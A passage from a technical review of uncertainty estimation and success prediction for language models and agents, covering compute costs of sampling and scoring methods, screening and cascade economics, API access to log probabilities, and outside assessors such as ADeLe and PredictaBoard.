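Semantic entropy was clearly better than the log probability only on SQuAD, which has the longest answers. On the other datasets, generating ten times as much text brought practically no improvement. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which should help more with long answers because there are more ways to phrase them. But SQuAD was the only dataset with long answers, and even there the log probability did better for one of the four models.

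The models in this comparison had no post-training. Post-training often makes the probabilities of single answers less reliable, so sampling may help more with the assistants most people use.

### Computation and delay

Ten samples require about ten times the computation of one, but they need not take ten times as long. Kim and colleagues timed their methods on 200 examples from each of two datasets, using a 4-billion-parameter model on part of one Nvidia H100 chip. The table gives the median number of seconds per example, including the answer itself:

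| | CoQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 4.14 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 8.73 | 2.16 |
| One answer plus 40 partial passes | 6.35 | 2.48 |
| One answer plus 40 partial passes and ten samples | 10.77 | 3.76 |

The last two rows differ mainly in the ten samples, so the difference between them is roughly the time the samples took. On CoQA this was about 4.4 seconds, hardly longer than the 4.14 seconds for one answer. On SQuAD it was about 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.75 for one answer. The sampling times are approximate because they are differences between medians.

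Sampling ten replies is fast because the chip can generate them in parallel. The chip has to load the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, but one load can produce the next token of all ten replies. If the chip is otherwise idle, the user waits little longer for ten replies than for one. On a busy server, the ten replies take up capacity that could have served other users, and a provider that charges by the token bills for all of them.

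Kim and colleagues propose the method with 40 partial passes as an alternative to sampling. It switches off a random 15% of the attention heads (the components that bring in information from earlier tokens) in one layer and measures how much the predictions for the finished answer change. In a 36-layer model, the first 22 layers run once and the last 14 run once for each of 40 random selections. This takes about 16 times the computation of scoring the answer once ((22 + 40 × 14)/36). The method added 2.2 seconds on CoQA, about half as much as semantic entropy, but was slower than semantic entropy on SQuAD.

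The method did about as well as semantic entropy when the answer was in a text supplied with the question. On TriviaQA, where the model had to answer from memory, the method usually did worse than the log probability of the answer, and never better, though the log probability requires no extra computation.

### Scoring a finished answer

A model can score all the tokens of an answer in parallel, so scoring an answer of hundreds or thousands of tokens takes much less time than generating it. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, measured this with an 8-billion-parameter model that took an average of 12.79 seconds to write an answer with its reasoning. They then made small random changes to the numbers that represent each token and recorded how much the probabilities of the written tokens varied. Twenty such passes took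 0.90 seconds in total, or 7% of the generation time. Another version, which calculates the most damaging small change, took 0.28 seconds, or 2%, and used about 3 gigabytes of extra memory.

These scores show which steps in an answer are doubtful, but Wen and colleagues state that the scores are not calibrated probabilities of error. When the same model made a mistake in solving a mathematics problem, the 0.28-second version ranked the first wrong step in the top tenth of steps 45% of the time. Ranking steps by their least probable token did so 19% of the time.

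The method also helped correct answers. GPT-5.6 inspected the highest-scoring tenth of the steps and suggested corrections, and the smaller model then revised its answer. On one set of 100 mathematics problems, this procedure reached 51% accuracy, compared with 33% for a single answer and 43% for a majority vote. But the researchers used it only for questions on which several sampled answers disagreed. Finding those questions required generating many complete answers, so the 0.28 seconds are a small part of the time the whole procedure takes.

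Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, estimate uncertainty using the gradient, which measures how much the answer's average token probability changes when each of the model's parameters changes slightly. They take a large gradient as a sign that the model's knowledge is unsettled. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass, which runs through the model's layers in reverse. They combine the gradient's size with the average of p(1 − p) over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability of each token. This average can be calculated from the token probabilities alone.

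They tested four open models on two sets of questions. The times are per answer and exclude writing the answer itself:

| Method | Seconds | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of p(1 − p) | not timed | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gradient | 0.06–0.15 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Gradient and p(1 − p) together | 0.06–0.15 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Self-check after sampling five other answers | 3.06–7.14 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
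| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 5.24–11.29 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The gradient method was 46 to 107 times faster than the methods that sample answers. But its speed is a poor measure of its usefulness, because most of its success comes from the token probabilities, which are available without it. Adding the gradient raised the AUROC by 0.03 on TruthfulQA and by 0.01 on TriviaQA, where the gain could be due to chance.

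The slow methods were not reliably better. The self-check did best on TriviaQA, but semantic entropy did worse than the average of p(1 − p) on both sets. All these AUROCs are too low for judging individual answers, and Grünefeld and colleagues say the large variation between models and test samples currently rules this out.

Both the gradient method and the method of Wen and colleagues require access to the model's internals and an answer to score. Reducing the scoring time from ten seconds to a tenth of a second does not shorten the run that produces the answer.

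### Stopping early

Zhu and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed for generation. Their measure uses the model's highest raw scores for each token, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. It averages the values for the few most extreme tokens and stops generation when no new token has entered that group for a while.

With Qwen3.5-4B, stopping early lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.002 on two sets of questions, but it saved few tokens. The average number of tokens fell from 19.4 to 16.3 on CoQA and from 15.7 to 11.7 on questions about news articles. Stopping early saves these tokens only if the user discards the answer, since otherwise the system still has to generate the rest of it. The method could save much more on outputs of thousands of tokens, but Zhu and colleagues did not test long outputs.

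The AUROCs may also be too high, because the researchers marked answers with ROUGE-L, which favours short answers, and the average of the most extreme tokens tends to rise with answer length.

They also trained a separate small model to predict this uncertainty score from the question alone. On three sets of questions, its AUROC for predicting Qwen3.5-4B's errors was 0.72 to 0.73, compared with 0.75 to 0.79 for the score from the partial answer. The base system has to generate answers for the training questions, but the small model, which has 2 billion parameters, can then imitate the self-estimate for a new instance by reading only the prompt. A version trained on the scores of another language model, Gemma4-4B, predicted Qwen's errors almost as well, which suggests that much of what it learned is how difficult the questions are.

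### When the estimate is almost free

Log probabilities add almost nothing to the cost for a user who wants every output anyway, and they can prevent some of the harm from failures. Suppose a run costs $0.104, as in the first example, and a wrong answer costs $10 if somebody relies on it. A warning after the run can prevent the $10 loss, although the $0.104 is already spent. When runs are cheap and mistakes are expensive, it hardly matters that the estimate comes after the run, as long as it comes before anyone uses the answer.

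For expensive runs, the timing matters more, because rejecting an instance after a complete run saves none of the cost of that run.

### Screening instances before a run

Whether it pays to screen instances beforehand depends on more than the price of the estimate. Let C be the cost of a run, V the value of a success and s the cost of the estimate. Suppose screening rejects a share r of the instances, and a fraction q of those would have succeeded. The owner saves the cost of running the rejected instances but loses the successes among them, and pays for an estimate on every instance. The average gain per instance is

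gain = r(C − qV) − s

Screening therefore pays if s is less than r(C − qV).

If all the rejected instances are hopeless, q is zero and only the costs matter. If C is $0.104 and a stated confidence costs $0.0042, screening saves money when it rejects more than 4% of the instances. If 30% of the 10,000 instances are hopeless and the estimate identifies them perfectly, screening saves $270. It saves more if the system can continue from the prompt it has already read.

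Real estimates also reject instances that would have succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.62, which would divide software repairs roughly into a better half with a success rate of 43% and a worse half with 27%. Suppose each attempt costs $5.50, as in the example of the 50-step agent. This is the average gain from rejecting the worse half, before paying for the forecast:

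| Value of a successful repair | Gain per task from rejecting the worse half | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.40 | Attempt none |
| $16 | $0.59 | Attempt the better half |
| $50 | −$4.00 | Attempt all |

This forecast changes the best decision only when a success is worth between about $13 and $20. If a success is worth $10, even the better half loses money, because 43% of $10 is less than $5.50. If a success is worth $50, rejecting the worse half gives up successes worth far more than the runs would cost, so the owner should ignore the forecast even if it is free.

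If a success is worth more than $5.50, a perfect forecast would save $3.58 per task by avoiding the 65% of attempts that fail. Whether the forecast costs one cent or twenty makes little difference to that saving. For expensive runs, the main problem with agents' current forecasts is that they do a poor job of distinguishing attempts that will succeed from those that will fail.

### Choosing among systems

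When a self-estimate requires running the system, an owner choosing among several systems has to pay to run them all. With five systems that each cost $0.104 per run, running all of them and keeping the most confident answer costs $0.52 per instance. Asking each for its confidence beforehand and running only the most confident one costs $0.125 per instance.

Either way, the owner has to be able to compare the confidences. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier to predict right answers from the gradient scores of three models, and on average it did slightly worse than chance on the fourth. A score that ranks one model's answers may mean something different for another model, so each system needs its own calibration on instances with known results.

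A cascade is a cheaper arrangement. A cheap model answers every instance, and software passes an instance on to an expensive model only if the cheap model's confidence is below a threshold. If the cheap model costs c, the expensive one C, and a share e of the instances goes on to the expensive model, the average cost is

c + eC

This is less than C as long as e is below 1 − c/C. With costs of $0.01 and $0.104, the cascade saves money unless it passes on more than 90% of the instances.

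On the medical licensing questions, for example, GPT-4o gave its answer letter a probability above the best threshold about 72% of the time, and 98% of these answers were correct. A cascade would send the other 28%, of which 66% were correct, to a stronger model. If that model answered 85% of them correctly, overall accuracy would rise from 89% to 94%. At the prices above, the cascade would cost $0.039 per question, 62% less than using the stronger model for every question.

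In a cascade, a self-estimate still requires running the cheap model, but that model's answer is often good enough to keep. The savings shrink as the cheap model's cost, c, approaches the expensive model's cost, C. Instances passed on to the expensive model cost $0.114, compared with $0.104 without the cascade, and the user has to wait for both models to answer.

Poor log probabilities limit what a cascade can achieve because confident errors never reach the stronger model. In the medical example, these errors make up 2% of the accepted answers, or 1.4% of all questions, and improving the stronger model would not remove them. A threshold also can't separate answers with identical confidence, such as the many that GPT-4o Mini scored at exactly 1.0.

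### Actions that cannot be undone

For an agent that can send emails, delete files or spend money, the cost of tokens may matter less than the effects of its actions. An estimate based on the finished run comes after the agent has acted. Unless the owner can give each run its own copy of the environment, sampling ten complete runs is worse, because the agent could send ten emails.

The agent writes an action as text before software carries it out, so the software can check the action's log probability first. However, this probability concerns only that single action, not the success of the whole task.

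Software can also sample several proposals for the next action without carrying any of them out, as in the robot experiments, and stop if they disagree. In the 50-step agent example, nine extra 200-token proposals at every step would add 90,000 output tokens, or $1.80, to a $5.50 run, if the proposals share one reading of the record. If only three of the 50 actions are irreversible, checking only those costs about $0.11.

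## What deployed systems let users see

A model computes the log probability of an agent's next action, but the agent's owner can check it only if the model's provider reveals it. Most people use commercial models through an API, an interface that sends requests to the provider's computers and returns what the provider chooses. In late 2026, this usually excludes log probabilities for the newest models.

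### Which models return log probabilities

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers moving to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to remove requests for log probabilities. For slightly older models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove these requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". This setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have the "none" option, so they never return log probabilities. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that they can return log probabilities with reasoning switched off, although OpenAI doesn't state this. Models that support the feature can return at most 20 alternatives for each token, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*.

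Requests for log probabilities may fail even when they are permitted. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the log probability of the chosen token, but three produced a server error when the user asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed.

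Anthropic lets developers use its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for log probabilities as ignored, and the field for them in the reply as always empty. The developer gets no error message, and software that adds up an empty list of log probabilities gets zero, which could be mistaken for certainty because a log probability of zero means a probability of 1. The document covers only the compatibility layer, so it doesn't establish what Anthropic's own API returns.

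Google added log probabilities for its Gemini models to its cloud service, Vertex AI, in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, explained that they let users see the probability of the chosen token and its top alternatives. That October, users reported in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that the feature had stopped working for Gemini 2.5 models without any announcement they could find. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, others said they had lost it from one day to the next on previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

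J_Kvt, a user on Google's forum, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the missing log probabilities were a bug. Someone replied that this was intended and that 3.X models no longer return log probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reply is weaker evidence than official documentation and doesn't identify its writer as a Google employee. But it is consistent with another user's report, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that Google's newer Interactions API has no settings for log probabilities.

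It is less clear whether DeepSeek, a Chinese company, provides log probabilities. Its 2025 reasoning model returned an error when developers requested them, according to Apidog's *DeepSeek API*, a copy of the company's documentation from that time. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* lists four settings that don't work while the newer V4 Pro reasons. Log probabilities aren't among them, so V4 Pro may return them, but the list doesn't confirm that it does.

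Models with public weights are the most dependable source of log probabilities. DeepInfra, a company that runs models for its customers, returns them for each generated token and up to 20 alternatives at each position. People who run such a model on their own computer can get the full probability distribution over its vocabulary and the activations that a probe needs.

Providers rarely date their documentation, so the last column below gives the day on which the information stood as described, where that is known.

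| Provider and model | Log probabilities | Alternatives per token | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No | None | 25 November 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None | 22 October 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently, with reasoning off | Up to 20 | 22 October 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude, through the compatibility layer | No | None | 24 November 2026 |
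| Google: Gemini 3.X (forum reply to J_Kvt) | No | None | 26 August 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash (according to J_Kvt) | Yes | Number not given | 26 August 2026 |
| DeepSeek: V4 Pro, while reasoning | Unclear | Unclear | Undated |
| DeepInfra: hosted models | Yes | Up to 20 | Undated |

### What the returned figures leave out

A limit of 20 alternatives per token gives users enough to compare the probabilities of multiple-choice letters, but not to calculate exact entropy. Suppose the 20 most likely tokens have a total probability of 0.95 and the remaining 0.05 is spread evenly over 1,000 others. Those hidden tokens add 0.05 × ln(20,000), or about 0.50 nats, to the entropy. For comparison, a choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

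The limit can also ruin an average, because OpenAI returns −9999 in place of the log probability when the software picks a token outside the 20 most likely. One such value in a reply of 200 tokens lowers the average log probability by about 50, which makes the geometric mean of the token probabilities nearly zero. A user can avoid this by substituting the log probability of the twentieth alternative, since the chosen token can't have been more likely than that.

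OpenAI returns log probabilities only for text the model generates. Users therefore can't score text written by someone else, and couldn't repeat Phalod's experiment, which scored the full wording of every answer option. The self-check P(True) would still work, because it needs the probability of only one generated token.

OpenAI's response format has fields for the log probabilities of message and refusal tokens, but not for those of tool calls. Agents typically use tool calls for actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, so an agent's owner may be unable to check the probability of an action even if the model returns log probabilities for its messages. One workaround is to have the agent write its commands as ordinary text, which other software then carries out.

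### Hidden reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, the probabilities of the visible answer describe text written after the model has largely settled on a conclusion. If x is the prompt, r the hidden reasoning and a the answer, the probability of the answer before the run is

p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

where the sum runs over every course that the reasoning could take. The log probability of the visible answer gives only the last factor, p(a | x, r), for the one course that the model happened to take.

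Suppose a model's reasoning leads to answer A 60% of the time and to answer B 40% of the time, and the model then writes the answer it has reached with a probability of 0.99. Before the run, the probability of A is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. The user sees 0.99 whichever answer appears. The same information is lost when the first token of a reply settles the answer, but here the user can't look back at the point where the answers diverged.

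For most current commercial models, this problem doesn't arise, because they return no log probabilities at all while reasoning:

- OpenAI's log probabilities cover only the tokens of the visible message. Its GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 models don't return even these when they reason.
- Anthropic's compatibility layer returns neither log probabilities nor Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's own API can return a summary of the reasoning.
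- The forum reply about Gemini 3.X rules out log probabilities for any part of the output. Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason before answering, and it is unclear whether its log probabilities cover the reasoning.
- DeepSeek returns the full text of V4 Pro's reasoning. Its 2025 reasoning model returned the text too, but no log probabilities for the reasoning or the answer.

Open models avoid the restriction. Fu and colleagues could measure confidence throughout the reasoning because they used models with public weights.

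Users of commercial models may be losing less than it seems. In Mallappa's audit, the length of the reasoning predicted which chains were right better than the lowest windowed confidence did. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each reply, so a user can compare several replies to the same question by the length of their hidden reasoning, although whether length predicts correctness would need checking on the system in question.

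### Why identical calls can differ

The same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities on different calls, even if the model hasn't changed. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

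The probabilities a language model gives one user can change with the traffic on the server. To use its chips efficiently, a provider processes requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the service. The model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, and the software may divide these additions differently depending on the batch size, which can change the results. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, analysed this effect in 2025.

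Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this. It makes the software choose the most likely token every time, but the rounding happens earlier, when the model computes the scores. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.4001 and 0.3999, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the reply may differ completely.

Rounding has little direct effect on the estimate for a single token. If it changes the difference between two options' scores by 0.02, the probability of either option changes by at most 0.005. This would rarely matter for ranking answers, unless many of them lie very close to a threshold. The larger risk is that a second call may produce a different reply and score that text instead, so users should take the log probabilities from the call that produced the answer.

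As a partial remedy, OpenAI used to let developers send a number called a seed, and the system would try to make the same random choices each time. OpenAI warned that "Determinism is not guaranteed" even with a seed, and has since marked the seed as deprecated, meaning developers should stop relying on it.

Users often can't set the temperature to zero on the newest models. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting for GPT-6.2. Anthropic rejects values below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models, and the setting has no effect on DeepSeek's V4 Pro while it reasons. Random sampling of tokens is then likely to cause far more variation between calls than rounding does.

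People who run an open model themselves can keep the batch size, software and hardware the same. This removes the variation caused by other users' traffic, although some software may still add numbers in an unpredictable order.

### When the model changes

Users can correct inflated probabilities with past results, but each correction is fitted to one version of one model. In the earlier example of temperature scaling, dividing the scores by 4 lowered a probability of 0.98 to 0.73. Suppose this correction fits a model that is right 73% of the time. If an update then widens the difference between the two scores from 4 points to 8 without making the model more accurate, the same correction gives 0.88, which is 15 percentage points too high.

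Successive models can differ much more, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did on the medical practice questions. An unannounced update to the same model would probably have a smaller effect, but the user would have no reason to look for it.

OpenAI's replies could once include a system fingerprint, a code for the configuration running the model, which helped users notice some changes. OpenAI has deprecated this too. Developers can request a particular version of some models by using a name with a date, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, but OpenAI's list has no dated versions of the GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 models.

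The remaining safeguard is to keep marking a sample of new results and compare their success rate with the estimates. In the example, 100 marked answers would probably reveal the 15-point error, because the standard error of a 73% success rate would be 4.4 points. A user would need about 315 marked answers for a 5-point error to equal two standard errors.

Even a user who avoids updates can't keep using a commercial model indefinitely. Several experiments on log probabilities used GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, and OpenAI plans to shut down both on 14 January 2027. Anyone who has fitted a threshold to these models' probabilities will have to fit a new one for another model, which may not return log probabilities.

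### What is left without log probabilities

Repeated sampling still works because it needs only the answers, but each additional sample requires another complete run. It also has an advantage over the log probability of a visible answer, because the system reasons afresh in each run. In the example with answers A and B, about six of ten runs would give A, which shows uncertainty that the probability of 0.99 doesn't reflect.

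Providers have made sampling slightly less convenient. Older OpenAI models could return several replies to one request, but newer ones reject the setting that allowed this, according to a later version of OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. Anthropic's compatibility layer also allows only one reply per request. Users must therefore resend the prompt for each sample, which adds little to the cost when the outputs are long. More seriously, users who can't change the temperature can't fit it to improve the calibration of semantic entropy.

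A model can state its confidence without a further run, either before starting the task or in a few extra tokens added to the answer. Users who switch to stated confidence may get less accurate estimates, however, because it ranked answers worse than the answer letter's probability did for every model in the medical study. Getting a low-compute estimate before the run is also harder with GPT-6.2, because users can't set its reasoning effort below "low", so it may work on the task first.

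An outside predictor needs only graded results from past runs, so it can make a prediction about a new instance without running the system on it. Changes to the system also affect the predictor, because its training data describes how an earlier version performed.

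## Comparisons with predictors that do not run the system

Assessors are outside predictors that learn from a system's past results, so they don't need to run the system for each new instance. The remaining questions are whether their predictions are as good as self-estimates and what resources they take to obtain.

### How an assessor works

Building and using an assessor takes four steps:

1. Run the base system on a set of test instances and mark each result.
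2. Describe each instance by features that one can compute without running the system.
3. Train a classifier to predict the marks from the features.
4. For a new instance, compute the features and query the classifier, then decide whether to run the system.

*Predictable artificial intelligence* illustrates this with self-driving cars and two features, how winding the road is and how foggy the weather is. For one car, a simple curve based on the road alone predicts success well. Suppose past journeys give

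P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(3 − 0.5w)))

where w is the number of bends per kilometre. The chance of success is then 95% on a straight road, 50% with six bends per kilometre and 12% with ten. The passengers can look up the road on a map and decide before they leave.

Zhou and colleagues imagine six cars, each with an average performance of 62.5%. Fog or bends explain the failures of four cars, but the failures of the other two follow no simple pattern in fog or bends. An assessor can therefore predict poorly because its features are poor or because the system is hard to predict.

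### GPT-3's probabilities against an assessor

*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) compared an assessor with the self-estimates of four GPT-3 models. The models had to convert untidy data into a standard form, for example by rewriting dates from several time zones in one format. Each prompt contained zero to ten worked examples.

The features were very simple. For every piece of text in the prompt, the software recorded 54 yes-or-no properties, such as whether it contained punctuation or started with a digit. It added facts about the model, including its number of parameters. The classifier was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 100 decision trees. The researchers trained it on 194,000 results from 26 models, four from OpenAI and 22 from Google. They kept each test instance out of the training data for every model, so that the assessor could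 not learn a test question's difficulty from another model's result on it.

The self-estimate was the probability that GPT-3 gave to its output:

| Model | Success rate | AUROC, assessor | AUROC, self-estimate | Brier, assessor | Brier, self-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, 350 million parameters | 52.4% | 0.901 | 0.908 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| Babbage, 1.3 billion | 58.0% | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.141 | 0.116 |
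| Curie, 6.7 billion | 62.5% | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.130 | 0.108 |
| Davinci, 175 billion | 68.9% | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.125 | 0.096 |

The self-estimates were better on both measures for all four models. The differences are small compared with how much either method improves on always predicting Davinci's success rate, which would give a Brier score of 0.214. About half of the difference in Brier score for Davinci came from the assessor's calibration, which a correction fitted to past results could improve.

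The assessor made its predictions without running GPT-3. Each prediction takes roughly 1,400 numerical comparisons, whereas Davinci does calculations with billions of parameters for every token.

Zhou and colleagues then tried a cautious rule, which rejected a prompt only if the assessor estimated its chance of success at below 1%. This removed 5,340 prompts, just over a fifth of the total, and avoided 46% of the failures. It also lost 226 (1.6%) of the correct answers. The assessor's estimates were too low, since 4.2% of the rejected prompts would have succeeded. By the break-even formula for screening, the rule is still worthwhile as long as a correct answer is worth less than about 24 times the cost of a run.

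This task was unusually favourable to both methods. Davinci succeeded 56% of the time with one worked example in the prompt and almost 90% with ten, so a predictor could do fairly well by counting the examples in the prompt. GPT-3's probabilities were also well calibrated on this task, unlike those of many newer models.

An assessor is useful for new tasks only if its features mean the same thing in those tasks. For example, the one that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia failed on arithmetic.

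### Describing tasks by what they demand

The yes-or-no properties in the GPT-3 experiment give no useful information about a chemistry question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* replaces them with features intended for any task. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales, each rating one demand of a task. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how much material it contains. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above.

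For example, in a classic puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble without Sally knowing, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A question about what follows from four statements of the type "all A are B" may rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

One can rate systems on the same scales from their past results. A system with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities will probably fail a task that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task requires level 4 of the second ability and the system reaches only level 2. In practice, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each system, using the demand ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. Their collection of rated tasks, ADeLe, contains 16,108 instances from 63 tasks, and they used it to study 15 language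 models.

ADeLe's assessors had an average AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.01 on familiar tasks, and 0.81 and 0.02 on new ones. The competing assessors used numerical representations of the text or a language model fine-tuned to predict success. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's authors, gives an ECE of 0.022 for ADeLe outside the training distribution, compared with 0.075 for a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. AUROC differed only marginally. The ratings therefore mainly improved the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, which matters most for a new task because there are no marked results yet to correct them.

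These AUROCs are not directly comparable with the 0.53 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues measured for agents' forecasts of software repairs, because very different tasks are easier to rank by likelihood of success. Suppose a system gets 95 of 100 easy questions right and 10 of 100 hard ones. A predictor that only identifies which set a question comes from has an AUROC of 0.93, although it cannot rank any two questions from the same set. Much of ADeLe's 0.84 may come from distinguishing easy types of task from hard ones, which is more useful to someone with a varied workload than to someone whose agent only repairs software.

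### What the ratings cost

GPT-4o, a language model, rated the ADeLe instances because the task required 289,944 ratings, 18 for each of 16,108 instances. An assessor of this kind therefore still requires running a language model, though not the base system.

The cost depends mostly on the length of the rating instructions, because each scale describes every level and gives three examples of each. Suppose each rating requires reading 1,500 tokens, including the instance, and writing 10. At the illustrative prices used earlier, 18 ratings cost about $0.11. A complete run in the earlier example costs slightly less, $0.104, so screening such a task with these ratings would lose money. For the 50-step agent, whose run costs $5.50, the ratings add 2%.

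A provider's discount for repeated text could lower the figure, because the instructions make up most of the input and are the same for every instance. Using a cheaper model for the rating could also lower it. Zhou and colleagues tested two alternatives to GPT-4o in the supplement to the version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2026. The ratings describe the instance rather than the system, so an owner choosing among 15 models pays for them only once.

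### How much work an assessor can safely accept

*PredictaBoard* tests pairs of a language model and an assessor to measure how many instances the model can take on. It raises the acceptance threshold until the model's success rate on the accepted instances reaches a required level, then records the share of all instances still accepted. An owner cannot get this share from an AUROC.

The ten invented instances from the first section show how quickly that share can shrink. Predictor A had an AUROC of 0.69. An owner who requires a 70% success rate can accept the predictor's top seven instances, of which five succeed. At 75%, the owner can accept only the top four. At 90%, the owner can accept none, because one of the four instances with the highest estimate fails.

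Real assessors behaved similarly. Most that PredictaBoard tested performed close to chance, and only a few came near an AUROC of 0.7. The share of instances they could accept fell sharply once the required success rate reached 90%, and was smaller still on question types absent from the training data.

This result limits the case for assessors as much as overconfidence limits the case for self-estimates. An assessor with an AUROC of 0.7 can help an owner save money by skipping runs that will probably fail, but it usually cannot identify a large set of instances on which the system is safe to use unsupervised. The data-wrangling assessor could reject a fifth of all prompts with few mistakes, but a predictor that is good at rejecting hopeless cases may still be bad at certifying good ones.

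### The time a person would need

For agents, there is a predictor with a single feature: how long the task would take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, fits curves that relate an agent's success rate to this time. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person would need, h is the time at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

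Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of tasks that take a person two hours and 80% of those that take 24 minutes. Then h is 120 minutes and k is 0.86. The curve gives a 90% chance of success for a ten-minute task and 23% for an eight-hour task. In the contract game, where accepting is worthwhile if the chance of success exceeds one half, the owner should accept every task that would take a person less than two hours.

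This estimate covers the whole task, is available before the run and requires no computation by the base system. It is also easy to explain, since a manager who knows nothing about log probabilities can usually guess whether a job would take a colleague ten minutes or a day.

But the guess may be wrong, especially for a software bug whose cause nobody has found. The curve also gives the same estimate for every task of the same length. Copying 200 addresses and finding one subtle error may each take two hours, but they are unlikely to be equally hard for an agent. ADeLe distinguishes these cases by rating the amount of material in a task separately from the abilities the task requires. Human time is therefore most useful when tasks range from minutes to days, and of little use for choosing among repairs that would all take about an hour.

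### Whether a model knows anything special about itself

Self-estimates would have a lasting advantage if a model had information about its own chance of success that no outside predictor could obtain. Kadavath and colleagues found little sign of such information, since two models predicted each other's results about as well as their own. Newer experiments have tested the idea more thoroughly, and their results partly conflict.

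In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two language models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU exam questions were correct. When the input included the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. Qwen gets more MMLU questions right (83.5% against 78.3%), so it is more likely to detect a wrong answer.

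The researchers therefore repeated the experiment without the answers, which made the predictors assessors. Neither model was noticeably better at predicting itself. Accuracy was 77.6% when Llama predicted its own success and 78.2% when Qwen did so.

These two figures are weak evidence against self-knowledge. Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted "correct" would be about as accurate as either model. A measure of ranking such as AUROC would be a better test. However, Xiao and colleagues found similar patterns with other models and with predictors that had no training.

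Their main experiment trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the marked answers of eight different models. They compared this general predictor with the self-check P(True), in which each model judges its own answer. The table gives the AUROCs on MMLU:

| Model whose answers are judged | Self-check | General predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.584 | 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.877 |

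The general predictor was not trained on results from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B. It performed much better than Llama3-70B's self-check. At a tolerated error rate of 5%, users could keep 30.0% more answers with the predictor than with Llama3-70B's own confidence. The predictor had almost no advantage over the self-check of Qwen3-32B, a newer reasoning model.

The comparison doesn't separate self-knowledge from training, because the general predictor had learned from thousands of marked answers and the self-checks had not. A fairer comparison used Qwen3-8B for both roles. It predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.835 when trained only on its own results and 0.867 when trained on the results of eight models, so results from other models improved its predictions more than any special access to itself did.

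This general predictor reads the finished answer, so it requires running the system first, as log probabilities do. Adding the letter of the chosen answer to the question raised the predictor's accuracy by 7 percentage points, and adding the full wording of the reply raised it further. An assessor that works before the run does not have this information.

### Where models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) report the contrary result in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models read a question. Some probes predicted the success of the model whose activations they used, while others predicted the success of a different model.

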